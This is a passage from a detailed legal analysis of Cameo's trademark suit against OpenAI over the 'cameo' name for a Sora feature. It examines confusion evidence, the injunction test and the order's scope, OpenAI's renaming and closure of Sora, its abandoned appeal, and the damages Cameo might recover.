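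None of the eight factors favoured OpenAI. Three were neutral, mostly because the judge lacked evidence, and a fourth barely helped Cameo. Her decision rested on the other four, which she treated as the most important. On those four, she found that the two companies used the same distinctive word for similar videos and that viewers had little reason to investigate.

On the strength of the mark, Judge Lee found that the word was at least suggestive and that many people knew it as Cameo's brand. OpenAI later disputed that recognition in fighting the dilution claim, according to Mondaq's *The Cameo Battle When Trademark Fame Meets the Fame Test*. Dilution law protects only marks that the general public across the country widely recognizes, so Cameo could fail that test and still have a strong mark for infringement. But OpenAI's evidence on recognition could also weaken Cameo's forward-confusion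 case, because a Sora user who had never heard of Cameo could hardly assume that it was involved.

OpenAI would run a risk by arguing that few people knew Cameo. Proof of that might help Cameo show reverse confusion, because a little-known company's name is the most likely to become associated with a much larger company that uses it.

The finding on buyer care also depends on the theory of confusion. People usually take more care over expensive purchases. Sora was free at launch, and someone making a joke clip had little reason to check who had licensed what. A customer deciding whether to pay Kevin O'Leary's price for a video would probably look more closely. Judge Lee treated everyone as a member of the general public "without any particular sophistication", which is reasonable for forward confusion because the people most at risk were using or watching Sora. For reverse confusion, the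 court would focus on Cameo's paying customers, and OpenAI could argue more strongly that they were careful.

Judge Lee gave another reason for her finding on buyer care, unrelated to price. She wrote that the public had no meaningful way to check whether the companies were partners when the same name was attached to similar videos. That's a little too strong, since anyone could have searched online, but very few people do that before forwarding a funny video.

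### The Sora watermark and the dragons

OpenAI argued that people could see where its videos came from. Sora's watermark on videos of real people had its own name and logo but not Cameo's name, so a viewer of the Jake Paul greeting would see "Sora" on the screen.

Judge Lee gave two reasons why this did not settle the matter. The first was that Cameo was also concerned that people would wrongly believe it had partnered with OpenAI. A laptop can carry its maker's name and an "Intel Inside" sticker, and buyers understand that two companies are involved. Similarly, the Sora logo identified the app that had made the clip but did not rule out that Cameo had lent its name to the feature. OpenAI's history of partnerships made that a natural assumption.

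Her second reason was that people saw the word "cameo" outside the watermark. It appeared in the app, and OpenAI's users and the press used it for the finished videos as well as the feature. Cameo quoted a *Saturday Night Live* joke of 11 October 2025 about an update that let Sora users "create cameos of themselves in video". A viewer could therefore see a clip with a Sora watermark and a caption calling it a "cameo".

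Third-party websites also joined the two names. Within a month of the launch, Cameo found cameoAI.org, SoraCameos.app and CameoSora.com. SoraCameos.app listed the celebrities whose likenesses were available on Sora, in a layout that Cameo said closely imitated its own catalogue of talent. The sites show how quickly the name spread to places where OpenAI didn't control the wording or the watermark, though they don't prove that any visitor mistook one company for the other. Judge Lee cited Cameo's allegations about the sites, among other support, when she found that people called Sora's videos "Cameos".

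The judge should have given the watermark somewhat more weight. A viewer who knew what Sora was would have realized that Paul had never recorded the greeting, and so would not have mistaken it for an authentic video from Cameo's marketplace, which was one of the two mistakes that worried her. But by November neither side had established how many viewers noticed the logo, or how many of those knew in October 2025 what it meant. Under the reverse-confusion theory, the watermark might even hurt OpenAI, because people who repeatedly saw "Sora" and "cameo" together would learn to connect the word "cameo" with OpenAI.

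OpenAI's other main objection was that celebrity greetings were a small part of what people did with the feature. Users put themselves, their friends and their pets into scenes that nobody could film or would order from Cameo, such as a person flying on a dragon or a pet on the moon. Judge Lee accepted that Sora made a wider variety of videos, but said that the services were similar "at least in part" and that some of Sora's videos were virtually indistinguishable from Cameo's.

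This is a good answer on the law, because a company can infringe a trademark without confusing people every time it uses the word. It doesn't establish how large the overlap was. Many users would have had reason to think of Cameo if one Sora video in five starred a celebrity with an open likeness, but few would if it was one in five hundred. The November order doesn't include a figure, and OpenAI is best placed to supply one.

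Cameo could also say that its videos were more varied than OpenAI suggested. In its complaint, it mentioned videos of the actor Elijah Wood introducing a Dungeons & Dragons campaign and Santa Claus giving advice on behaviour, as well as "nonsensical" videos made as internet memes. It also argued that Sora's cartoon characters overlapped with Cameo Kids. Judge Lee recorded that argument in a footnote but did not rely on it much.

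### Had anybody actually been confused?

Cameo gave the court three kinds of examples of confusion, all from the first four weeks after Sora's relaunch. The most detailed is a customer-service chat from 13 October 2025. A Sora user wrote to Cameo because Sora had classed her as a teenager and would not let her make funny videos of herself. The Cameo agent guessed that she wanted to sell videos on Cameo's marketplace. The user explained that she had made "my own cameo with my face" and couldn't use it. They misunderstood each other for about four minutes because each was using "cameo" to refer to a different company's product.

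When Cameo explained that Sora wasn't its product, the user replied that ChatGPT had told her to message that address. Cameo argued that even OpenAI's own AI tools were confusing the two services. The user's reply weakens the example, because trademark law is concerned with mistakes made by people. She may have simply followed directions, with no opinion about who ran Sora. But the shared name is the most likely reason the chatbot sent her to Cameo, and she carried on the conversation without noticing anything wrong. The chat also fits either theory, because she may have thought that Cameo had made the feature or that Cameo's help desk belonged to OpenAI.

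The second example is a reply on X to Mark Cuban, who had just announced that his "Cameos" were open on Sora. The writer asked whether Cuban was "automating his @Bookcameo with Sora 2", using the name of Cameo's official account, and added sarcastically that nothing could go wrong. Cameo took this to mean that the writer believed Cuban was using Sora to fulfil orders from Cameo's customers. If so, this example is the closest match to the judge's theory, because the writer knew of both companies and assumed a connection between them. But the post may have been a joke about the shared name by someone who was not confused. Judge Lee cited the part of the complaint that contains the post but did not discuss it.

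Cameo also showed that Instagram users had tagged its account, @cameo, in posts about the Sora feature. Some may have believed the account belonged to the feature, while others may have typed the obvious name without thinking about who owned it. A careless tag can still do some harm by placing Cameo's name beside an AI-generated video, but it is weak evidence of what the person believed.

This is too little evidence to estimate what share of Sora's users were confused. The complaint doesn't say how many tags there were, and it identifies only one misdirected inquiry, at a time when hundreds of people were making videos of Cuban alone. Judge Lee wrote that she would not weigh the evidence heavily because of its "limited scope", and found that it favoured Cameo only marginally.

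The law did not require more evidence at that stage. The Ninth Circuit said in *Wells Fargo v. ABD Insurance* (2014) that evidence of actual confusion matters less when a court considers a preliminary injunction, because the parties have had little time to gather it. Cameo had had four weeks, during which OpenAI admitted only invited users to Sora. Confused people are also hard to find, because someone who wrongly assumes that two companies are partners has no reason to write to either of them about it.

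Cameo can't expect many new examples of confusion, because OpenAI renamed the feature after the November order and the public saw the old name for only about two months. Cameo could ask for OpenAI's customer-service records, which might show Sora users writing in about videos they had bought from Cameo. It could also commission a survey.

In a typical consumer survey, researchers show people the product as customers would see it and ask who makes it and whether the maker is connected with, or has permission from, another company. The usual design comes from a 1976 case brought by the maker of Eveready batteries. Here the researchers could show one group the Sora app with the feature labelled "cameo" and a second group the same screens with the label "Characters". Some people in the second group would name Cameo anyway, because the videos look like Cameo's or because they were guessing. Researchers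 would subtract the percentage who named Cameo in the second group from the percentage in the first to estimate how much confusion the name itself caused. Courts have often treated a difference of 15 per cent or more as support for the trademark owner, and one below 10 per cent as evidence for the other side.

The November order mentions no survey from either side, but a survey could test several of the points that Judge Lee had to infer. For example, researchers could show people the Jake Paul greeting with and without the watermark. To test reverse confusion, they would have to question likely Cameo customers instead and show them Cameo's marketplace. Both companies would argue about the details, since the results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and what they show them.

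Such evidence will matter more if the case goes to trial. In *Yuga Labs v. Ripps* (2025), a dispute over digital collectibles, the Ninth Circuit overturned a trademark owner's victory because the trial judge had found likely confusion without a trial. Chambers concludes that owners must prove confusion with evidence of what consumers perceive and how the parties market and sell their products. Judge Lee cited *Yuga Labs* several times in November. Her findings are compatible with that ruling because she was predicting the outcome of the case, not deciding it.

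### What changed in February

The clearest change in the February order concerns marketing. In November, Judge Lee excluded material from Cameo's reply brief, including its marketing evidence, but wrote that she would consider it when she decided on the longer ban. In February she found that OpenAI "is employing a nearly identical marketing strategy", in a passage that both Bloomberg Law and Creative Collaboration quoted.

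That finding almost certainly strengthened Cameo's position on the marketing channels factor, which had been neutral three months earlier. According to Wong, Cameo alleged that OpenAI had copied its method of using celebrities for promotion and had recruited Paul, Berwick, Cuban and Snoop Dogg. Cameo's complaint had listed Snoop Dogg as one of the stars on its own marketplace. Both services featured celebrities in their videos and also used them for advertising, so a fan of Snoop Dogg might have heard about a Cameo video and a Sora cameo from him.

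OpenAI could reply that almost every consumer app now pays famous people to promote it. The Ninth Circuit gave that kind of argument some support in *Network Automation v. Advanced Systems Concepts* (2011), when it said that two companies' use of the same very common marketing channel, such as the internet, reveals little about whether people will confuse them. But Judge Lee used the word "strategy", which suggests something more specific than a shared channel. Celebrities advertise much less often by inviting fans to have a personalized video made than by posing with a product.

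Her view of the videos stayed much the same. As in the Jake Paul example, she reasoned that the products "may be indistinguishable to the consuming public" because the same celebrities had appeared on both services, Wong reported. She also found the name similar enough to Cameo's mark to confuse users, according to *U.S. court bars OpenAI from using 'Cameo'* (Mehta, 2026).

The press reports describe no new finding on OpenAI's intent, product expansion or how many people had actually been confused. They also don't mention evidence on whether Cameo's customers and Sora's users were the same people, the other gap Judge Lee identified under marketing channels in November.

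## Why did the court act before trial, and what did it forbid?

Judge Lee predicted that Cameo would prove infringement, but to get an order before trial, Cameo also had to show that waiting would do it lasting damage, that the burden on OpenAI did not outweigh that damage, and that an order would serve the public. Most plaintiffs with good cases have to wait for trial, because an early order may restrain a company that later turns out to have done nothing wrong.

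### The four-part test

These requirements, together with likely success, come from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had tried to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California to protect whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that an applicant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It ruled for the Navy because the public interest in realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals. An applicant with a serious grievance can therefore still lose on one of the other requirements.

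The Ninth Circuit also allows a "sliding scale" variant. An applicant who faces far greater hardship than the defendant can win with a weaker legal case, provided that it raises "serious questions". The court held in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011) that this approach survived *Winter*. Raising serious questions takes more than a plausible claim but less than a probable win, and later decisions describe the standard as a "fair chance of success". The applicant must still show likely irreparable harm and a benefit to the public.

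The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out both versions of the test in November, but Judge Lee did not need the easier one, the sliding scale, because she found that Cameo would probably win. The sliding scale might have helped Cameo if a higher court had found the dictionary argument closer than she did, since that court could still have called it a serious question. Cameo would then have needed the hardship to tip "sharply" in its favour, and Judge Lee had found only that it tipped in Cameo's favour, not that it did so sharply.

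Cameo's lawyer, Timothy Byron, argued that the company needed immediate help "to preserve the status quo", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI, Cameo face off over TRO in trademark fight*. In *GoTo.com v. Walt Disney* (2000), a dispute over similar logos, the Ninth Circuit defined the status quo as the last uncontested position before the controversy, which in that case meant the time before Disney adopted its logo. Under that definition, the status quo for OpenAI would be the time before 30 September 2025, so Cameo could seek to preserve it by having OpenAI change an app that people were already using. The definition helps trademark owners because courts are more reluctant to grant orders that disturb the status quo.

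### Harm that money cannot repair

Harm is irreparable if a payment after trial would not make up for it. If Cameo had lost a thousand orders at known prices, a jury could add up the loss, but it would have much more trouble putting a dollar amount on a change in what people think of when they hear the company's name.

Under a law that Congress passed in 2020, courts presume that a trademark owner who is likely to win will suffer irreparable harm. Courts had long applied this presumption, but they disagreed about whether it survived *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that patent owners were not automatically entitled to an injunction. In *Herb Reed Enterprises v. Florida Entertainment Management* (2013), a dispute over the name of the vocal group the Platters, the Ninth Circuit decided that the presumption had not survived. It overturned an injunction because the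 trial judge had relied on general statements about reputation instead of evidence.

Congress restored the presumption of irreparable harm in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020. Once a trademark owner shows that it will likely succeed on infringement, the court presumes irreparable harm, and the defendant has to rebut that presumption. Twelve days after Judge Lee's emergency order, the Ninth Circuit (2025) quoted that provision in *IYO v. IO Products* and upheld a finding of irreparable harm. It also said that it reviews such findings only for clear error, so OpenAI would have had difficulty overturning Judge Lee's finding on appeal.

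Judge Lee applied the presumption and added that Cameo would have met the requirement without it. She accepted that Cameo had spent nearly a decade connecting its name with authentic meetings between celebrities and fans. She wrote that if OpenAI kept using the name, people would associate it with "mass-produced AI-generated content" instead, and the change would be irreversible.

The concern is reasonable because someone who used Sora every day would have seen "cameo" attached to synthetic clips far more often than to Cameo's greetings, which most people buy only occasionally. Even if a judgment two years later had made OpenAI stop using the name, millions of people would still have associated it with those clips. Cameo can set standards for what it sells under its own name, but in the meantime it would have had no control over the Sora videos, including what strangers made Jake Paul's likeness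 do.

Her alternative finding of irreparable harm had weaker support than the presumption. She cited *Herb Reed* for the rule that losing control of a reputation can be irreparable. The same decision requires evidence of the harm, and for that she cited Cameo's complaint. Cameo's own AI videos for children also weaken the claim. The presumption made these weaknesses much less important because it required OpenAI to show that the harm was unlikely, not just that Cameo had proved little.

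Judge Lee rejected OpenAI's argument that Cameo faced only "economic harm", which damages can repair, because it did not address Cameo's claim about its reputation. The argument was sound for lost sales, since a fan who made a free greeting on Sora instead of buying one from Cameo cost the company a sale with a known price.

Her February order described much the same danger to Cameo's brand, as Wong reported.

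### Did Cameo wait too long?

A company that tolerates a rival's name for a long time will struggle to persuade a judge that it needs emergency help, because a long delay suggests a lack of urgency, as the Ninth Circuit said in *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985). OpenAI made this argument against Cameo, which it said had waited "a full month" after the Sora app's debut before asking for an order.

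Cameo applied to the court on 30 October, thirty days after the launch. OpenAI had spent twelve of those days considering Cameo's letter before refusing to change the name. Judge Lee counted from the refusal and found that Cameo had not delayed unnecessarily in the eight days before it applied.

Her approach makes sense because trademark owners would have to sue first and negotiate afterwards if courts gave them only a few weeks from a product's launch. Both companies also agreed to a timetable that had them filing briefs until 10 November, so neither treated the matter as a same-day emergency.

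### OpenAI's launch and the public's vocabulary

OpenAI's only argument on hardship was that a ban would "harm OpenAI's ability to successfully launch its Sora app" and other functions of the Sora 2 model. Judge Lee gave this argument little weight because the harm would come from OpenAI's own probable infringement. She relied on *Triad Systems v. Southeastern Express* (1995), in which the Ninth Circuit said that profits a defendant loses from an activity that is probably unlawful deserve "little equitable consideration".

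The *Triad* rule is somewhat circular. The balance of hardship is supposed to protect a defendant in case the judge's prediction about the trial is wrong, but under the rule courts discount the defendant's losses by assuming the prediction is right. A company with a respectable defence can therefore lose a great deal by changing a name it later turns out to have been entitled to use.

OpenAI's facts were still weak. By 21 November the app had been out for more than seven weeks and no longer required an invitation, so a ban could hardly prevent its launch. OpenAI could keep every function and change only the label. Its argument was also hard to reconcile with its fair-use defence. If "cameo" merely described the feature, another description should have worked nearly as well, and the more OpenAI stood to lose by giving up the name, the more the name looked like a brand. OpenAI could answer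 that replacing any familiar label costs money and confuses users, even if the label is purely descriptive, but it did not estimate that cost.

Judge Lee dealt with the public interest in a few lines. Courts in the Ninth Circuit accept that preventing consumer confusion serves the public. OpenAI argued that the public also had an interest in "not eliminating dictionary meanings", but she rejected this because it depended on the company's claim that it was using the word descriptively. She could have added that her order barred the word only as a mark, so everyone, including OpenAI, could still use it in its dictionary sense.

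Cameo's likely success on infringement thus largely decided the other three elements. It triggered the presumption of harm, reduced the weight of OpenAI's losses and settled where the public interest lay. This is common in trademark cases. OpenAI had itself won a preliminary injunction protecting its own name, which the defendants challenged in the Ninth Circuit in *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc.* (2024).

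### Why Cameo did not have to post a bond

A federal rule, Rule 65(c), gives defendants some protection if the court's forecast is wrong. Under it, the judge requires the applicant to provide security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. If it later turns out that the court should not have restrained the defendant, the defendant can recover its costs and losses from that security.

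In November, OpenAI asked for "a significant bond" but didn't propose a range or supply any evidence of what it might lose. Instead, it asked to file a separate brief on the amount. At the hearing, Judge Lee refused that request because of the urgency and set no bond. Ninth Circuit decisions allowed her to omit the bond because they require the party facing the order to show that one is needed and let a judge set the amount at zero. She left OpenAI free to raise the matter again and said she would reconsider it if she granted a preliminary injunction.

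The omission could have cost OpenAI money, because a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond, as the Supreme Court noted in *W. R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983). OpenAI changed the name while the November order was in force, so it will probably have to pay for the switch itself even if it wins at trial. A bond set in February would have come too late to cover that expense and could have covered only losses from keeping the new name. Neither Wong nor Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'* mentions a bond in reporting the February injunction.

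### From the hearing to the emergency order

The November hearing most likely took place on Friday 14 November. The legal newspaper Daily Journal had announced earlier that week that it would be on Friday, and on Monday 17 November it reported what the judge had said there. Judge Lee's written order dates the hearing to Tuesday 18 November, the day after that report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025) dates it to 11 November, which was Veterans Day, a federal holiday when the courts are normally closed. The discrepancy has no legal effect.

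Judge Lee opened the hearing by saying she was "inclined" to grant the order, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces restraining order over 'cameo' feature, judge says* (2025). OpenAI's lawyer, Margret Caruso of Quinn Emanuel, did not appear to have changed the judge's mind by the end. Judge Lee issued the written order on Friday 21 November, and it took effect immediately. Engadget dated it to the following Monday, when much of the technology press reported it.

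### What the November order forbade

The ban is one long sentence, and each clause sets a limit. The table gives hypothetical examples of what the ban did and did not forbid.

| Clause | OpenAI could not | OpenAI could |
|---|---|---|
| "Cameo", or any mark that includes it or is confusingly similar | Label a button "Kameo" | Label it "Characters" |
| Use as the name of a product, service, feature or functionality | Invite users to "create your Cameo" | Explain on a help page that a dog makes a cameo in a sample clip |
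| Sora's video products, and any successor "however named" | Close Sora and revive the feature's name in a new video app | Use the name for a text-only writing tool, though Cameo could sue over that separately |
| Related marketing, promotion and distribution | Advertise "Cameos" in Apple's App Store | Mention "cameo" in a statement about the lawsuit |
| Commerce in the United States | Offer a "Cameo" feature to users in Chicago | Offer one only to users in Toronto |

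The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave three examples of forbidden variants: "Cameos", "CameoVideo" and "Kameo". OpenAI could not use any mark that contained the word "Cameo", so it could not argue that "CameoVideo" was different enough to avoid confusion. The order also barred marks that did not contain the word but were confusingly similar to it. "Kameo" plainly was, because people would say it the same way. Something like "Guest Star" would have been a harder case, since courts compare meaning as well as appearance and sound. OpenAI had to judge such cases at its own risk, because a court can punish disobedience as contempt, but the name "Characters" avoided the problem.

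The marketing clause is the least clear. For Sora's features, the order bans "Cameo" only when used "as the name of" something, and it is unclear whether that limit also applies to advertisements. Suppose OpenAI had run an advertisement saying "Mark Cuban makes a cameo in your birthday video", which uses the word in its ordinary sense. The order restricts only use of "the mark", which suggests the advertisement would have been allowed. But it would also have reminded people of the old name, so a cautious lawyer would have told OpenAI to use different wording.

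Several news reports made the ban sound wider than it was. For example, TechCrunch's *OpenAI learned the hard way that Cameo trademarked the word 'cameo'* (2025) said the order stopped OpenAI from using the word, or similar-sounding words and phrases, on Sora. Read literally, that would have required OpenAI to remove a user's comment about a film cameo, which the order did not do.

The order names the defendants (five OpenAI companies) and their officers, directors and employees. It does not mention Sora's users, who could go on calling their videos cameos, or the independent websites that had combined the names "Sora" and "Cameo". Under federal procedure, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the defendant. So a celebrity who promoted "Sora cameos" at OpenAI's request might have been at risk, but a fan who used the phrase out of habit would not have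 been.

Without the successor clause, OpenAI could have moved the feature to an app with another name and argued that the ban covered only Sora. The clause is still limited to video generation, which matches the dispute, because the judge had considered confusion only between two services that supplied short videos.

The order applied only in the United States because trademark law works country by country. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Lanham Act's main infringement provisions cover only uses of a mark in American commerce. OpenAI had also launched the app in Canada and said in its launch post that it intended to expand quickly to other countries. The order let it keep "cameo" outside the United States, though having two names for the social network's central feature would have been awkward.

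### What the order left alone

The order did not require OpenAI to change how the feature worked. Jake Paul could still let strangers use his likeness, and a stranger could still make a clip of him wishing somebody a happy birthday. The order allowed such a clip as long as OpenAI did not call it a cameo.

The order therefore dealt with only part of the harm Cameo feared. It could stop OpenAI from teaching people that "cameo" meant an AI-generated clip, but people could still grow used to free synthetic greetings or wonder whether a video they had received was genuine.

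### How the feature became Characters

TechCrunch reported that the Sora app still used "cameo" on the afternoon of Monday 24 November, three days after the order took effect. Gizmodo also found the word when it tested the app, and asked OpenAI whether it intended to comply. It noted that OpenAI capitalized the word when referring to the feature, as companies do with brand names.

The order took effect immediately, so OpenAI's use of the name for three more days could have given Cameo grounds to complain to the judge. But courts usually consider whether a company took all reasonable steps to comply, and changing a term throughout an app, a website and a store listing over a weekend takes some work. Cameo's public response was mild. Its chief executive, Steven Galanis, told CNBC that he hoped OpenAI would "agree to stop using our mark permanently", as Engadget reported.

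OpenAI renamed the feature Characters after 24 November 2025 and before the injunction of 14 February 2026. ARY News' *OpenAI blocked from using 'Cameo' brand after federal court decision* (2026) attributed the change to the November order. February headlines saying that OpenAI "must stop" using the name could mislead, because the feature had already been renamed.

OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters", a word that had been available from the start. On the day of the launch, an outside programmer, Simon Willison (2025), explained "cameos" as a way to capture a video version of yourself or your friends and use them "as characters in generated videos". This makes OpenAI's prediction of serious harm to its launch harder to believe, although "characters" is a less exact word for real people who appear as themselves.

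### From the emergency order to the February injunction

On 19 December, three days before the temporary restraining order was due to expire, Judge Lee extended it by 45 days, Bloomberg Law reported. Federal rules limit such orders to 14 days, with one extension of the same length unless the defendant agrees to more, but the limit applies only to orders issued without notice to the other side. OpenAI had received notice, filed a brief and argued at a hearing. The order still lasted about eleven weeks, a long time for an emergency measure.

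The 45-day extension from 22 December ended on 5 February, nine days before the injunction, but Chambers describes it as running "through February of 2026", which would leave no gap. Any gap probably made little practical difference, because OpenAI would have had to undo its own renaming to use it.

Judge Lee granted the preliminary injunction early on Saturday 14 February. The injunction had a purpose even after the renaming because OpenAI had changed the name under a court order that was about to end, had not accepted Galanis's invitation to give up "cameo" for good, and still maintained that it was entitled to use the word. Without a new order, OpenAI could have brought the name back the day after the old one expired.

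The new ban resembles the November one. Bloomberg Law and Engadget both say it covers the word "cameo" and confusingly similar names in Sora. Neither mentions the November order's terms on successor products, marketing or the limit to American commerce, but the judge may have kept them and the short news reports left them out.

The main difference is that the injunction applies until the lawsuit ends, unless Judge Lee or a higher court changes it first, whereas the November order had a fixed expiry date.

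## What happened to the appeal, to Sora and to the rest of the lawsuit?

In American federal courts, a losing party usually has to wait for the final judgment to appeal, but it can appeal an injunction earlier because the injunction restrains it immediately. On 11 March 2026, twenty-five days after Judge Lee issued the injunction, OpenAI gave notice that it would ask the Ninth Circuit to reverse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). In February, the company had told Reuters that it looked forward to "continuing to make our case", as ARY News reported.

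On 16 April, five weeks after the notice, OpenAI asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss the appeal. It had decided to close Sora during those five weeks.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on Tuesday 24 March that it was closing Sora, in a post on X that began "We're saying goodbye to Sora" and gave no closing date. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson said that demand for computing power was growing and that Sora's researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world, which OpenAI hoped to use in robotics.

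Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to put its money and chips into business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* also described a shift towards coding tools and corporate customers.

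OpenAI attributed Sora's closure to computing power and priorities, and there is little reason to suspect that the trademark order contributed. The company had already renamed the feature, and the order let it keep the feature running. The closure also appeared to end a deal with Disney, Engadget reported, which would be a lot to give up over a feature's name. OpenAI did give the closure as its reason for dropping the appeal.

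Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI's motion described Sora as having shut in March, but OpenAI only announced the closure that month. The app and website worked until 26 April, ten days after the motion, and OpenAI scheduled the API, which let other companies' software use Sora, to close on 24 September. The injunction therefore still covered products in use when OpenAI gave up its challenge. But OpenAI had little reason to pay lawyers to win back a feature name for an app that was about to close.

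### What OpenAI gave up with the appeal

A company needs the appeals court's permission to withdraw an appeal, but courts seldom refuse. Weld's *OpenAI Drops 9th Circ. Appeal Over 'Cameo' TM Block* (2026) described the appeal as abandoned the day after OpenAI filed its motion.

Without an appeal, the injunction stays in force and no higher court reviews Judge Lee's reasoning before trial. OpenAI cannot file again, because the rules allowed it only thirty days from the order. It can ask Judge Lee to lift or narrow the injunction, but under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Sharp v. Weston* (2000), it would have to show a significant change in the facts or the law. The closure of Sora might qualify. OpenAI would gain little from the request unless it wanted to use the name "Cameo" for a new video product, since the November order also covered Sora's successors.

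OpenAI might instead have asked the Ninth Circuit to cancel the injunction. Appeals courts sometimes do this when events make an appeal pointless, so that the losing side is not left with a ruling it could not challenge. But the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that a party that chooses to end the dispute, in that case by settling, is not normally entitled to this. OpenAI closed Sora voluntarily, so it would have had a hard time getting the order canceled. Other trademark owners can still cite Judge Lee's reasoning, although no other judge has to follow it.

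OpenAI also avoided the risk of losing in a published Ninth Circuit opinion, which would have bound every federal trial court in the western states. It could easily have lost, because appeals judges give trial judges considerable leeway on preliminary injunctions, and the Ninth Circuit had ruled against OpenAI's side in the "io" dispute only three months earlier. The argument about the dictionary meaning of "cameo" deserved a hearing, because it depended partly on how strictly a judge should define a description, which is a question of law. But OpenAI was about to close the product, so it had little to gain from winning.

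OpenAI can still make that argument at trial. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), Judge Lee's provisional findings will not bind anyone there. If OpenAI loses, it can appeal the final judgment and raise the same legal question in the Ninth Circuit.

### Why the lawsuit outlived the app

Cameo asked for money as well as a ban, and closing a product does not undo what happened while it was open. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a dispute over a trademark licence, the Supreme Court said a suit can continue as long as there is any chance of money changing hands.

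Even Cameo's request for a permanent ban may survive. Stopping the disputed conduct usually isn't enough to end a case, because the defendant could start again once the case was thrown out. *Already v. Nike* (2013), another Supreme Court decision, shows what is enough. Nike had sued a small shoe company, Already, which responded by attacking the validity of Nike's trademark. Nike ended the whole dispute by giving a broad, binding promise never to sue over Already's existing shoes or anything close to them. OpenAI could try the same with a binding promise never to call a video feature "Cameo", which is roughly what Cameo's chief executive asked for in November 2025. Closing Sora is a weaker assurance, because OpenAI could build another video app.

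The closure could make some of the evidence harder to get. OpenAI told users that it would permanently delete their Sora data, after a last chance to export it if the company was able to offer one. That data could show how many videos starred celebrities. The November order doesn't include that figure, which is important for judging how much the two services overlapped. A company in a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, whatever it tells its users about deletion, and a judge can penalize it if it doesn't. Cameo's lawyers would be wise to ask early for usage totals and samples of the celebrity videos.

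### What money could Cameo win?

OpenAI used the name from 30 September 2025 until at least 24 November, about eight weeks. Cameo asked for nearly every available remedy, and if it proves infringement at trial, the Lanham Act lets it recover money "subject to the principles of equity", which gives the judge wide discretion.

| Cameo's request | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's profits | Sales connected with the infringing name, after which OpenAI has to prove its costs and any sales the name did not produce |
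| Cameo's own losses | That the use of the name caused a loss, and a reasonable basis for estimating it |
| Up to three times those losses | That the circumstances justify more, as compensation and not as a penalty |
| Legal fees | That the case is exceptional, for instance because OpenAI's position was unusually weak |
| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence, under California law |

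In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a trademark owner can recover an infringer's profits without proving that the infringement was wilful, though a judge should give the infringer's state of mind great weight. That ruling helps Cameo, but Sora probably made no profit. The app was free at launch. OpenAI's closing notice explains what users can do with credits they bought, so Sora had some revenue, but it seems unlikely to have covered the cost of generating the videos. If OpenAI proves that Sora's costs were higher than its sales, Cameo will have no profit to recover.

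Cameo could argue that OpenAI benefited mainly from new ChatGPT subscribers or investors' enthusiasm, but it would then have to connect that income with the name. In *Lindy Pen v. Bic Pen* (1993), a maker of "Auditor's" pens had shown likely confusion only among people who ordered by telephone. It recovered none of Bic's profits because it could not separate telephone orders from Bic's other sales. The connection between a ChatGPT subscription and the word "cameo" is much weaker than the connection between a pen order and the pen's name.

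Any award of profits may also depend on which OpenAI company earned the money. In *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out an award of nearly $43 million because it included the profits of affiliated companies that the trademark owner had not sued. Cameo sued five OpenAI companies on the day OpenAI announced a new corporate structure, and said in its complaint that it was suing the ones then registered in California. If Sora's income went to a different company, Cameo would need to add that company to the case.

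Cameo demanded a jury on every issue, but it will probably not get one to calculate OpenAI's profits. The Ninth Circuit held in *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A.* (2015), a case about Bob Marley merchandise, that the Constitution does not guarantee a jury for that calculation. A jury would decide Cameo's own losses.

Those losses are hard to isolate. If a fan wanted a greeting from a star who charges $1,500 and made one on Sora because it was free, Cameo lost the order because of the price and the technology. The fan would have done the same if the feature had been called Characters from the start. Cameo can recover only for customers it lost because of the word, such as somebody who searched for Cameo, landed on Sora and stayed there. Even then, its loss is only its commission, since the celebrity receives the rest. Cameo identified one misdirected customer in its complaint, a Sora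 user with no apparent interest in buying anything from Cameo.

A claim for corrective advertising looks more promising. The infringer would pay for a campaign to correct the public's mistaken impression. In *Big O Tire Dealers v. Goodyear* (1977), independent dealers had been selling "Big Foot" tyres when Goodyear launched a "Bigfoot" tyre with a national campaign that cost almost $10 million. The federal appeals court in Denver allowed the dealers $678,302. It took 28 per cent of Goodyear's spending, because the dealers operated in 14 of the 50 states. It then took a quarter of that, the share that federal regulators had made misleading advertisers spend on corrections. The Ninth Circuit has also accepted awards for corrective advertising. Cameo operates nationally, so it would not need to reduce the figure for geography, but it would need to find out how much OpenAI spent promoting the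 feature.

*Big O* was a reverse confusion case, and Judge Lee left that theory undecided in November. If Cameo wants a similar award, it has good reason to argue that theory again at trial.

The two companies will also have to reverse their arguments about harm. To get the injunction, Cameo argued that money could not repair the damage to its name, while OpenAI said the harm was only economic. At trial, Cameo will have to put a dollar figure on the damage, and OpenAI will say the figure is guesswork. Cameo can reconcile its positions by saying that the early order prevented most of the lasting harm and that it now wants payment for the eight weeks, although its claim will be smaller the more harm the order prevented.

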